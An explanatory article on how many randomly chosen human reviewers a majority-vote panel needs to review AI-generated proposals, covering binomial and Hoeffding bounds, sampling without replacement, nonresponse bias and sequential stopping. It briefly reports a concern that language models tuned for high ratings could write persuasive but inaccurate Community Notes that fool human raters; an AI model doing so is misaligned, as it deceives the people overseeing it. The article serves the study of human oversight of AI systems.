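# How large a human review panel must be to decide on AI-generated proposals by majority vote

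## What is a small review panel, and what is its majority supposed to show?

A review panel is a small group of people who decide something on behalf of a larger group. When an AI system produces a proposal, such as a draft policy or a software change, a panel can vote to accept or reject it so that the rest of the group doesn't have to read it. Choosing such groups by lot goes back to classical Athens. Statistics can precisely answer part of the question of how many people the panel needs, but the rest depends on what people want the vote to show.

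Suppose a software cooperative has 10,000 members and an AI that maintains its shared systems. The AI proposes a change, and 15 members chosen by lottery each read the proposal and vote. Nine approve, so the change goes ahead.

The *population* is the 10,000 members whose votes would count if all of them reviewed the proposal, and its size is N. The *panel* is the 15 members who did review it, and its size, n, is odd so that the vote cannot tie. The *sample majority* is the side that won in the panel, which here is approval. The *population majority* is the side that would win if all 10,000 members reviewed the proposal and voted. Nobody knows which side that is, because the panel voted so that the other 9,985 members would not have to.

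The *majority share*, p, is the fraction of the population on the winning side, and the *margin* is p minus one half. If 6,000 members would approve and 4,000 would not, p is 0.6 and the margin is 0.10. Newspapers would call that a 20-point lead, which is twice the margin, so anyone using opinion poll figures needs to check which of the two they have. The panel's own split, nine out of 15, is also 0.6, but it is only a rough estimate of p. If the population were split exactly in half, about three in ten randomly drawn panels of 15 would still have nine or more approvals.

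Another lottery might have picked a panel of 15 that voted the change down. With 6,000 members for it and 4,000 against, that would happen about 21 times in 100. The *failure probability*, δ (delta), is the highest chance of such a mismatch that the organisers will accept, and they must choose it before the lottery. A confidence level of 95% means δ = 0.05. A panel of 15 falls well short of that level on a 60–40 split, but would reach it on a 75–25 split.

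The *stream* is the continuing series of proposals or actions that an AI submits for review. Even a failure probability that sounds strict for a single vote, such as 5%, allows an average of ten mismatches a day when there are 200 votes a day.

### Matching the population and being correct

People may take the nine approvals as evidence that most of the 10,000 would have approved, which is a claim about people. They may also take them as evidence that the change is good, or at least safe, which can be a claim about the world. Even if all 10,000 would have approved the change, it could still be harmful.

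Suppose the AI proposes a site for a new park. Residents live in different places, and each would like the park nearby. Economists call this problem facility location. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of its test cases for how large a random panel must be (sortition is the choice of decision-makers by lot). In this model, the best site is the one with the smallest total distance to the residents. It depends only on where people live, so a panel that picks the site the whole town would have picked has fully succeeded. The best site for a real park may also depend on other facts, such as whether the land is on a flood plain.

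Suppose the AI is a coding agent and the proposal is a command to run on a server. Whether the command would delete the live customer database is a question of fact. If it would, but 9,000 of the 10,000 members would approve it because it looks like routine maintenance, a panel that approves it reflects the population's view and still allows the database to be deleted.

Political philosophers have long argued over this distinction. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) distinguish epistemic democrats, who think a best outcome exists regardless of the procedure and voting is a way to find it, from procedural democrats, who think an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it. The park example fits the procedural view, and the database example fits the epistemic one. List and Goodin also point out that when there are only two options, practically everyone in both camps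 recommends a majority vote. A yes/no ballot therefore looks the same on either view, so people can easily hold the vote for one reason and defend the result for the other.

The mathematical literature on group size and right answers descends from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under this theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a survey of such results, restricts them to decisions that are "correctness-apt", meaning that they can be factually correct or incorrect. The theorems do not cover whether the procedure was fair or legitimate.

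The two claims are harder to tell apart because their arithmetic is nearly the same. The chance that a randomly chosen member sides with the population majority is p, and the chance that the same person votes correctly on the database is that reviewer's *competence*. In both cases the panel's votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, and more tosses make the majority more likely to match the bias. Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) draw this parallel in *Representative Committees of Peers*. They study a random committee that settles a sequence of yes/no issues by majority, and they judge it against what a vote of the whole population would have decided on each issue. A committee member's preference is then a noisy estimate of what the majority prefers, much as the opinion of one of Condorcet's jurors is a noisy estimate of the truth.

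Unlike competence, p is always above one half except in an exact tie, because it is defined as the share of the larger side. Competence can fall below one half if the reviewers are not good enough at the task, and a larger panel is then more likely to reach the wrong decision.

The population majority that a panel should match is hypothetical. It is what 10,000 people would decide after reviewing the proposal, so a snap poll of members who have not read it does not measure it. Brustle and colleagues take a more demanding standard from the political scientist James Fishkin, who holds that a citizens' assembly should come close to what the entire population would decide if all of it deliberated. This standard is attractive but hard to check, because it is impractical to have 10,000 people deliberate just to find out whether a panel of 15 reached the right decision.

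Many real proposals raise both questions at once. On the social network X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models also write notes, while only people rate them. They warned that models tuned to earn high ratings might become very good at writing notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. Adding raters would not protect against such a note if it fooled the added raters too.

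How harmful an action is and whether the user asked for it can be measured separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding agent, describes a review of past coding sessions in which a model graded each session on two scales. One scale rated harm, from 0 for a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. The other rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A single yes/no vote would hide cases in which a user asked for a deletion and then regretted it.

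### Sampling reviewers and sampling proposals

Drawing 15 names out of 10,000 samples the reviewers. When proposals arrive in a stream, we can also sample the proposals by choosing which ones to review.

Suppose the cooperative's members can cast 600 votes a day and the AI submits 1,000 proposals. The organisers could assign 15 reviewers to each of 40 proposals. This would give them a reasonably reliable verdict on each of the 40 and, if they chose the 40 at random, a rough estimate of the share of all proposals the members would reject. The other 960 would go through, or wait, without a vote. The organisers could instead assign one reviewer to each of 600 proposals, which would cover far more proposals but make each verdict unreliable. Or they could spend all 600 votes on one proposal, estimate the share of members who favour it to within about four percentage points, and learn nothing about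 the other 999.

Researchers who evaluate AI models face the same trade-off. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) treat the number of items and the number of human ratings per item as separate choices within one budget. Two of the datasets they use are near opposite extremes. In one, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, which shows in some detail how a large group divides over each conversation. The other covers 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, who worked through the comments in batches of 20. It includes far more items but shows much less about how a large group would divide over any single comment.

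A reviewer who rates many proposals affects the result for each of them, so the choice of reviewers and the choice of proposals are not wholly separate in practice. Meir and colleagues study an extreme case, in which a single lottery selects a committee that then votes on every issue. Holding a new lottery for each proposal takes more work to organise, but it keeps one unlucky draw from affecting all the later decisions.

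Organisers must sample at random from whatever they want to generalise about. If a lottery picks the reviewers but the AI picks which proposals they see, the panel's majority is still fair evidence of what the population thinks of those proposals, but not of what it would think of the ones the AI held back.

### Where such panels exist

Panel voting on the actions of AI agents is mostly a proposal. The evidence about how it would work comes from related practices, each of which lacks some part of the cooperative's arrangement.

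Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 brought together 100 people to consider abortion, ageing and climate change, and its work led to a national referendum on abortion. Its members deliberated before taking a position, whereas 15 people voting separately on a software change would not. Trial juries offer little guidance on panel size either. Brustle and colleagues trace the number 12 to a Welsh king who, according to tradition, chose it in 725 to mirror the Apostles.

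*Random-Sample Voting* (Chaum, 2022) describes a system in which the voters do not meet. A publicly checkable lottery picks a small number of people, who receive ballots by post, research one question on their own and vote online. Closer contests need more voters. If 60% are in favour and the organisers will tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance of error, about a thousand are needed. According to Chaum, the system has been used for a binding election at the Council of Europe. It is the closest of these practices to the statistical model because it uses a random draw and a yes/no majority, though it was designed for questions that people put to each other rather than for AI-generated proposals.

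In data labelling, the panels are smaller and far more numerous. Pandita and colleagues describe three to five annotators per item as common practice, and the dataset's creators usually combine the answers into a single label. The annotators are a workforce, and often nobody has specified a population whose opinion they represent. The label records a fact in some tasks and a prevailing opinion in others, and for tasks like rating toxicity, it is disputable which of the two it records.

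In *generative social choice*, an approach to collective decisions, a language model writes the proposals. Fish, Gölz and colleagues tried it on abortion policy in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), starting with 100 US residents who wrote out their views at some length. The model then predicted how each participant would rate statements they had never seen, and wrote new statements meant to score well with a whole group. In each round, the procedure looked for a statement that a fifth of the participants could strongly agree with, added it to a list and set those participants aside. It stopped when the list had five statements.

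A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated the five statements. The researchers matched 20 of them to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This figure overstates the statements' quality a little, because the researchers chose the matching that maximized the ratings. A simpler list, which a model wrote in one go from the same answers, scored 78.

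This is purely a matter of matching people's views, since no outside fact makes one of the statements correct. Having new people judge the output was a sound precaution, because the model had already been given the first hundred people's views. But the list was meant to represent everyone in proportion, and a yes/no majority vote would have worked against that. One of the five statements clearly opposes abortion. It is on the list because a sizeable minority holds that view, but it would probably lose its own vote in a country where about 63% want abortion legal in all or most cases.

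Community Notes is the closest existing example of a human panel reviewing a stream of AI-generated proposals. X has admitted AI writers since September 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the largest of them produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that went on general display. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. The raters are volunteers who rate the notes that interest them, so they are not a random sample of any population. The scoring algorithm also requires agreement between people who usually disagree, so a bare majority is not enough.

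For AI agents, the usual panel has been one person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent, at the time, asked its user for approval before running commands or modifying files. If only the user's vote counts, the panel is the whole population, so there is no sampling error. But the user may still be wrong, or may click quickly and make a different decision than they would after reading the command properly.

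Anthropic has since moved away from the practice, partly because paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them. Since 14 August 2026, an automated check has replaced most of these prompts by default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in late October it began extending the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Those changes are rarer and matter more, and if panels ever vote on what agents do, they seem most likely to start there.

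## How many reviewers make the panel's majority match the population's?

If 60% of a large population would vote one way, a random panel of 67 people will reach the same decision at least 95% of the time. On a 55–45 split the panel needs 269 people, and on a 51–49 split it needs 6,763. The required panel size depends mainly on the margin. The size of the population has little effect until the panel makes up a noticeable share of it. These figures assume the margin is known, but it rarely is before a vote.

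### The exact calculation

Suppose first that the lottery returns each name to the hat after drawing it, so that it could pick the same person twice. With 15 draws from 10,000 members this hardly ever happens, and it keeps the arithmetic simple because every draw is independent of the others. Each reviewer then sides with the population majority with probability p. The number who do so follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance that exactly k of the n reviewers side with the population majority is

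C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Adding up this expression for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n gives the chance that the sample majority matches the population majority.

If the population splits 60–40 on a proposal, a randomly chosen reviewer sides with the majority with probability 0.6. In a panel of three, all three do so with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The panel's majority therefore matches the population's 64.8% of the time. It differs 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reviewer, so adding two reviewers reduces the risk of a mismatch by only 4.8 percentage points.

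Telgarsky (2009), in *Central Binomial Tail Bounds*, gives a convenient way to continue from there. Two extra reviewers can change the result only if the panel stood one vote apart and both of them vote for the trailing side. Sometimes they rescue a panel that was about to fail, and slightly less often they spoil one that was about to succeed. The net effect of going from n reviewers to n + 2 is to lower the failure probability by

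margin × C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2)

For p = 0.6 and n = 1, this is 0.1 × 2 × 0.24 = 0.048, which lowers the failure probability from 40% to 35.2%, as before. Repeating the step lowers it to 21.3% with 15 reviewers, 5.10% with 65 and 4.85% with 67, so 67 is the smallest odd panel that reaches 95% confidence.

On a 70–30 split, the majority of a 15-reviewer panel matches the population's 94.999% of the time. Strictly, that misses the target and 17 reviewers are needed, but the shortfall with 15 is too small for anyone to notice.

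If a coin toss settles ties, adding one reviewer to an odd-sized panel doesn't make it more reliable. A panel of 16 fails to match the population's majority exactly as often as a panel of 15.

### The Hoeffding bound

The exact sum doesn't make clear how the panel size depends on the margin, so people usually use the Hoeffding bound for this. It limits the probability that a sample average differs from the true average by more than a given amount, and it holds for every sample size. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) gives a proof that applies directly to the panel problem.

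Let S be the number of panel members who vote for the population's minority side. On average S is n(1 − p), and the panel fails if S reaches n/2.

For any positive number t, S reaches n/2 exactly when e^(tS) reaches e^(tn/2). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level with probability at most its average divided by that level. The failure probability is therefore at most the average of e^(tS) divided by e^(tn/2).

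Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(tS) is a product of n identical factors, one for each reviewer. A vote is either 0 or 1. Once its mean is subtracted, the average of its exponential is at most e^(t²/8), whatever the value of p. Putting the pieces together,

failure probability ≤ exp(−t × n × margin + n × t²/8)

This holds for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is 4 × margin. The result is

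failure probability ≤ exp(−2n × margin²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the panel size:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²)

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the formula gives a panel size of about 1.5 divided by the squared margin. If the population splits 60–40, the margin over one half is 0.1, which gives 1.5/0.01, or about 150 people.

| Split in the population | Margin | Exact panel size for 95% | Hoeffding panel size for 95% |
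|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 0.40 | 3 | 10 |
| 80–20 | 0.30 | 7 | 17 |
| 70–30 | 0.20 | 17 | 38 |
| 60–40 | 0.10 | 67 | 150 |
| 55–45 | 0.05 | 269 | 600 |
| 51–49 | 0.01 | 6,763 | 14,979 |

The exact column lists the smallest odd panel. The Hoeffding column lists the smallest whole number that satisfies the formula, so an organiser who wants to rule out ties would round even numbers up to the next odd number, such as 10 to 11 or 38 to 39.

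In both columns, halving the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 quadruples the panel size. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases it much less. At 60–40, the exact size goes from 67 to 133 and the Hoeffding size from 150 to 231. Chaum's figure for random-sample voting, about a thousand voters for a one-in-a-million risk at 60–40, is on the cautious side, since 691 are enough to guarantee that risk under the Hoeffding formula.

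The same inequality applies to any majority vote over independent samples. *Odds Law* (2026) uses it for repeated answers from an AI system, where p is the chance that one answer is correct. If p is below one half, the inequality instead bounds the chance that the majority is correct, and this bound shrinks as the number of answers grows.

### Why the bound gives larger panels

The Hoeffding sizes are more than twice the exact ones, and the proof loses precision in two places.

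One is the factor e^(t²/8), which ignores p and so has to cover the most variable case, an evenly split population. Individual votes vary much less in a 90–10 population. The older Chernoff bound keeps p in the calculation. For an even number of reviewers, it limits the failure probability to (2√(p(1 − p)))^n, which Telgarsky proves is tighter than Hoeffding's bound. It reduces the panel from ten to six at 90–10, but only from 150 to 148 at 60–40, so in close votes the loss must come from somewhere else.

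The exponential bounds overestimate the panel's failure probability because they are derived from Markov's inequality. Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022), in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities*, point out that the Chernoff bound has the right exponential rate of decline but that its ratio to the true probability has no upper limit. For a fixed margin, the true failure probability of a panel of n reviewers contains a further factor that shrinks like 1/√n, which the exponential bounds leave out. When the population splits 60–40, the Hoeffding bound on the failure probability is 3.5 times the true value for a panel of 15, 5.4 times for 67 and 7.6 times for 151.

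The overshoot in panel size varies less. For close votes at 95% confidence, the exact size is about 0.68 divided by the squared margin, while Hoeffding's bound gives 1.5 divided by the squared margin, so the ratio stays near 2.2. The 0.68 rule, which approximates the binomial by a normal curve, gives 68 people at 60–40 and 272 at 55–45, close enough for most planning.

Telgarsky gives an intermediate option, showing that for an odd panel the failure probability is at most half of (2√(p(1 − p)))^(n + 1). This bound is hardly more complicated than Hoeffding's, and it gives 113 people at 60–40 and 459 at 55–45. Zhu and colleagues give another option, with longer formulas that always stay within a factor of about two of the true probability.

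The Hoeffding bound is useful for a quick estimate and for showing that the panel grows with the inverse square of the margin. It also covers cases the binomial doesn't, such as reviewers who give scores between 0 and 1. But an organisation that has to find reviewers for every vote should use the exact binomial calculation, which a spreadsheet does instantly, rather than rely on the bound and recruit 150 people where 67 would do.

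The extra reviewers do make the panel somewhat more accurate. When the population splits 60–40, the majority of a 151-person panel differs from the population's only about 0.6% of the time. An organiser who wants that level of confidence would do better to choose a smaller δ than to get it by accident from a loose bound. The extra reviewers also don't protect against biased selection, which is a much more likely problem than bad luck in a fair lottery.

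### Drawing each person only once

A real lottery doesn't draw the same person twice, so each time a member of the minority is drawn, the next draw becomes slightly more likely to produce a member of the majority. This makes the panel a little more representative than the binomial calculation suggests.

The exact tool is the hypergeometric distribution. If D of the N members belong to the minority, the chance that a panel of n contains exactly k of them is

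C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

The numerator counts the panels with k minority members and n − k majority members, and the denominator counts all possible panels. Summing this fraction over every k above n/2 gives the failure probability. Greene and Wellner (2015), in *Exponential Bounds for the Hypergeometric Distribution*, note that the variance of k is the binomial variance multiplied by 1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1). This multiplier is close to 1 when the panel is a tiny part of the population and falls to zero when the panel includes everyone.

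If an organisation of 1,000 people would split 550 to 450, the panel needs 213 reviewers under the hypergeometric distribution, compared with 269 under the binomial. Dividing 269 by 1 + 268/1,000 gives 212.1, and rounding up to the next odd number gives the same 213 without the full hypergeometric sum.

Several inequalities cover this case, and some come much closer to 213 than others. The plain Hoeffding bound still holds, so 600 people would be enough. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, trace this to a result in Hoeffding's original paper. It shows that the average of any continuous convex function of the total, including the exponential in the proof above, is no larger when drawn names are not put back in the hat.

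Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, tightened the bound by accounting for the share of the population in the sample. His inequality replaces n in the exponent with n / (1 − (n − 1)/N), so each reviewer counts for more as the panel takes up more of the population. For the organisation of 1,000, this lowers the required panel size from 600 to 376. A more elaborate inequality from Greene and Wellner lowers it to 245.

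Serfling's inequality allows a nonzero failure probability even when the panel includes the whole population. For a group of ten that splits six to four, it allows 13.5%, although a panel of all ten cannot fail. Bardenet and Maillard fixed this for panels of more than half the population by using the factor (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which reaches zero when n = N. In practice, the fix barely reduces the panel size. For 1,000 people who split 51–49, Serfling's inequality gives a panel of 939 and the refined version gives 938, while the exact calculation gives about 870. Serfling also asked whether his (n − 1)/N could be replaced by the more natural (n − 1)/(N − 1). *Finite sampling inequalities* (Greene and Wellner, 2015) describes this question as still open, but choosing a panel doesn't depend on the answer.

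For a 55–45 split, the exact panel sizes at 95% confidence are:

| Population | Panel | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 213 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 263 | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 269 | 0.03% |

A town and a country with the same split of opinion need panels of about the same size, although many people expect a panel to need a fixed percentage of the population. Each randomly drawn reviewer votes with the majority with probability p, which is the same in both places, so n reviewers give about as much information about the country as about the town.

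Greene and Wellner cite a result showing that replacing the hypergeometric distribution with the binomial changes the probability of any event by at most (n − 1)/(N − 1). For a panel of n = 67 from a population of N = 10,000, that is less than 0.7 percentage points.

Population size matters when the vote is extremely close, because a margin of a few votes is a smaller share of a larger population. Suppose 10,001 people split 5,001 to 5,000. If we sampled people at random and could draw the same person more than once, we would need about 270 million draws to identify the winning side with 95% confidence, so it would be easier to count all 10,001 votes. *Approximate Majority With Catalytic Inputs* (2020), which studies how simple computing agents can identify a majority, proves that when the difference is one vote, the number of samples must grow at least with the square of the population for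 the error to become small.

### Can a cleverer method use fewer people?

Replacing a simple count of the panel's votes with another method of identifying the population majority could reduce the number of reviewers needed by at most a constant factor. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2018) shows that, for a choice between two options, any method that names the winner with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least some constant times ln(1/δ) / margin² votes. The Hoeffding formula for a simple count has the same form and differs only in the constant.

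They measure closeness by the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that would have to change to change the winner. With two options this is the same margin as the one used here, multiplied by N. If 10,000 people split 6,000 to 4,000, moving 1,000 votes produces a tie, and 1,000 is 0.10 of the population. (Strictly, it takes one more vote to reverse the result.)

The proof compares two possible populations, one in which 55% would approve the proposal and one in which 45% would. A method that works for every population with a margin of 0.05 must return "approve" for the first and "reject" for the second, using only the panel's votes. But small panels drawn from the two populations can vote much alike, and eight approvals out of 15 would be unremarkable from either. No method can reliably tell the populations apart until the panel is large enough for them to produce visibly different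 results.

Putting a number on this takes a measure of how different the two sources of votes are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average strength of evidence that one observation provides for its true source over the alternative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) works it out for two coins with biases of one half plus and minus ε: it is 4ε × atanh(2ε) per toss, or roughly 8ε² when ε is small. Here ε is the margin. The divergence of n independent votes is n times as large. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then states that any method's average failure probability over the two populations is at least

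¼ × exp(−n × divergence per vote)

To get this below 5%, a panel needs at least 20 people at 60–40 and 81 at 55–45. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a version with a better constant, which raises the minimum at 60–40 from 20 to 24. Bhattacharyya and Dey credit the two-option result to Canetti and others. *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) had already shown that known sampling methods were within a constant factor of the best possible.

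The gap between 24 and 67 exists only because the inequalities behind the figures of 20 and 24 are loose. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result showing that the best way to decide between two known sources of data is to compare how probable each source makes the data. If one population has 60% approval and the other 40%, and both are equally plausible beforehand, this comparison always favours the side with more votes on the panel. Majority vote is therefore the best rule, and the exact sizes in the first table are the true minimum for a fixed-size panel drawn from a large population.

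An organiser can still get below 67 by changing the problem, for instance by stopping the count early when the first votes are lopsided.

Pensia and colleagues point out that if one answer is likely enough beforehand, the required number of samples can fall to zero. Suppose members would approve 96 of every 100 proposals that an AI makes. A rule that approves everything without consulting anyone then matches the population 96% of the time, which beats a 95% target, but it wrongly approves every proposal that the members would have rejected. To avoid this, the target has to apply to each proposal separately, whether the population would approve or reject it. The panel sizes above meet that stricter standard.

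The panel need not grow much if the AI offers several versions of a proposal instead of one. Bhattacharyya and Dey show that when each person votes for one favourite and the option with the most votes wins, the required sample size still grows as ln(1/δ) / margin², however many options there are. For rules that use full rankings, such as the Borda count, which awards points by position, the required sample size also grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

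### What the lottery has to get right

All these numbers depend on three conditions. The lottery must give every possible panel of n people the same chance of selection, everyone selected must vote, and panel members must vote as they would if the whole population were reviewing the proposal.

The first condition is easy to break without noticing. A lottery among members who are online on a weekday morning, or among volunteers, gives a fair sample of only that group.

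The third condition is harder to check. Reviewers might vote differently if colleagues can see their names, or if the organiser pays them and seems to want approval. If one member of a 15-person panel persuades the other 14 during discussion, the vote reflects that member's presence more than the views of 15 randomly chosen people.

The guarantee doesn't require members to form their opinions independently, though people often add this as a fourth condition. Suppose all 6,000 supporters of a proposal, in a population of 10,000, copied their opinion from the same newsletter. The probability that the panel's majority matches the population's would be the same, because the hypergeometric formula uses only the number of supporters, the population size and the panel size. The randomness comes from the lottery that selects the panel. Bhattacharyya and Dey likewise note that their results assume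 nothing about how the votes are distributed beyond the margin. Shared opinions become a problem when the question is whether the majority is correct.

The lottery must draw each member separately, even if members of the same team vote alike. Suppose the 10,000 members work in 400 teams of 25, every team votes as a block, and 240 of the teams are in favour. If the lottery picks 75 individuals, the panel fails about 4% of the time. If it picks three whole teams to save effort, the panel still has 75 people but fails about 35% of the time, the same as a panel of three individuals, because each team's 25 votes are identical.

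### When some people don't answer

Real panels are most likely to break the second condition, that everyone picked must vote. Missing votes can bias the result if one side votes more often than the other. If votes are missing at random, they do little harm, since the panel is then just smaller.

Suppose 45% of the population supports a proposal and the rest oppose it, but supporters are 1.5 times as likely to respond to an invitation. The organisers invite 1,000 people at random and happen to reach 450 supporters and 550 opponents, the same split as in the population. If 60% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents respond, the proposal wins by 270 votes to 220, or 55.1%, even though most of the population opposes it.

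A larger sample makes this worse. The general formula for the share of approvals among those who respond is

(0.45 × 1.5) / (0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55) = 0.551

and the panel's result converges on that number instead of on 45%. With 15 respondents, the panel wrongly approves the proposal about 66% of the time. With 269, the size that should have given 95% confidence, it wrongly approves about 95% of the time, and with 1,001 it does so about 99.9% of the time. The small panel does better only because it is noisy enough to miss the biased answer more often.

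With enough respondents, the side with less support in the population wins the panel's vote if its response rate is more than p/(1 − p) times the majority's. That factor is 2.33 at 70–30, 1.5 at 60–40, 1.22 at 55–45 and only 1.04 at 51–49. At 51–49, response rates of 95% for the minority and 90% for the majority would therefore reverse the outcome. This makes the bottom row of the first table hard to apply in practice, because an organiser who recruited 6,763 people to settle a 51–49 question would also need almost all of them to vote, or a good reason to think that both sides respond equally.

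Inviting a substitute for each person who doesn't answer keeps the panel at full size but doesn't correct its balance, because the substitutes who answer also come disproportionately from the side with stronger feelings. Following up with the people originally drawn helps more, as does keeping the task short enough that people without strong feelings will still do it.

Organisers can also check whether the missing votes could have changed the result, without assuming anything about who is missing. Suppose the lottery picks 67 people, 60 of them vote, and the result is 38 to 22. Even if all seven missing people had voted with the losing side, the result would have been 38 to 29, so the full panel would have reached the same decision. If the result is 32 to 28, the seven missing votes could have changed it, and the organisers should try to reach those people before they announce a winner.

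## What if nobody knows in advance how close the vote is?

A panel of 67 gives 95% confidence only if the population splits 60–40 or wider, and the organisers are holding the vote because they don't know the split. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2018) describes the same problem in polling. Pollsters need to know the margin to choose a sample size, but they can't look at every vote to find it.

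Bhattacharyya and Dey point out that no sample size is safe for every possible split, because a single vote may decide the winner. So the organisers have to give up either the promise of a reliable answer in every case or the fixed panel size.

### Choosing a smallest margin that matters

The organisers can start by choosing a *minimum relevant margin*, the smallest margin at which picking the wrong side would trouble them. Suppose the cooperative chooses 0.10 (a 60–40 split), draws 67 reviewers and accepts whichever side wins. If the members actually split 55–45, the panel picks the wrong side about 20% of the time, and if they are almost evenly divided, it does little better than a coin toss. The organisers see only the panel's vote, and a result such as 36–31 could easily come from any of these populations.

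To avoid announcing winners on such weak evidence, they can set an *undecided zone*, a range of results around an even split for which they announce no winner. They might want two guarantees: that they announce the wrong side at most 5% of the time, however closely the population is split, and that they announce the right side at least 95% of the time when the split is 60–40 or wider.

The first guarantee is hardest to meet when the population is one vote away from a tie, because each vote is then practically a fair coin toss. In 67 tosses, a given side gets 41 or more about 4.4% of the time, so the organisers can announce a winner at 41–26 or wider and call anything closer undecided. But if the population is split 60–40, the majority gets at least 41 votes in only 47% of panels, so more than half of panels would end without a winner.

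Meeting both guarantees takes 268 reviewers. A side then needs 148 votes to win, and the result is undecided if there are 121 to 147 approvals. A panel of 67 is enough to tell a 60–40 population from a 40–60 one. Telling a 60–40 population from an evenly divided one takes four times as many reviewers because the difference is half as large, which has the same effect as halving the margin.

The organisers should also decide beforehand what happens to an undecided proposal. They can send it to a larger panel or to the whole population. If they let it lapse, an undecided result has the same effect as a rejection.

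### Estimating the margin from a first sample

Another idea is to run a small pilot, estimate the margin from it and then choose the panel size. Dey and Narahari study how many votes the estimate takes. When each person names one favourite, their method gets within ε of the true margin, as a share of the population, using

(12/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

votes. For ε = 0.10 and 90% confidence this is about 3,600. (They give 3,600 as the figure for 99% confidence, but their formula gives about 6,400 for that.) The constant is generous. For a yes/no vote, the usual normal approximation needs about 96 votes to get within 0.10 at 95% confidence, and 385 to get within 0.05.

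Measuring a margin of 0.10 takes more votes than making the decision, since even 96 is more than the 67 that would settle a 60–40 vote. A better method wouldn't help much, because Dey and Narahari also prove that the number of votes must grow with 1/ε² whatever the method. A pilot of 15 votes that splits 9–6 puts the margin at 0.10, give or take 0.25, which is too imprecise to be much use.

Counting the pilot's votes again in the final decision creates a further problem. If one side leads the pilot by chance, that lead can make a small panel look sufficient and also count towards the result. Suppose the organisers plan to stop after the 15 pilot votes if the split looks wide enough. A panel of 15 is sufficient for splits slightly wider than 70–30, so they stop at 11–4 or beyond. If the population is almost evenly divided, the wrong side gets at least 11 of the 15 votes 5.9% of the time. These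 early stops alone exceed the 5% limit on wrong decisions, without counting any errors made by larger panels.

Drawing new people for the decision prevents this double counting, but a misleading pilot can still lead the organisers to choose too small a panel. *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022) describes a method that needs no prior estimate of the margin. The method, for two-candidate elections held in districts, first guesses a large margin and draws a sample sized for it. It accepts the result only if one side wins clearly. Otherwise it cuts the guess to a third and draws a new sample, with a smaller allowance for error.

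The cooperative could do the same with a single lottery pool. It first asks 20 people and accepts a verdict only if the vote is 15–5 or wider, a margin the wrong side reaches about 2.1% of the time in an almost tied population. If neither side gets 15 votes, it asks 180 new people and requires at least 106 votes for one side. The third round asks 1,620 new people and requires at least 861. The allowed risk of a wrong verdict is 2.5% in the first round and halves in each later round, so the total risk never exceeds 5%. If the population is split 80–20, the first 20 people reach a verdict about four times in five. The drawback is that the organisers discard every vote from the failed rounds.

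### Stopping when one side is far enough ahead

A *sequential panel* collects votes one at a time and stops when the result is clear under a rule fixed in advance. The simplest such rule is to stop when one side leads by k votes. With k = 8, the panel could end at 8–0, 20–12 or 45–37.

Mathematicians call this process *gambler's ruin*. Two players start with k coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has none left. Here each vote is a round, and the lead is the net number of coins one player has won from the other.

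To find the failure probability, take any sequence of votes that ends with the population majority k ahead, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the minority k ahead. If the first has a votes for the majority and a − k for the minority, the probabilities of the two sequences are

p^a × (1 − p)^(a − k) and p^(a − k) × (1 − p)^a

The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, and this ratio doesn't depend on a. Every way of getting the right answer therefore has a mirror image that gives the wrong one and is less likely by the same factor. One side is bound to get k ahead eventually, so the two totals add up to one, and

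failure probability = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

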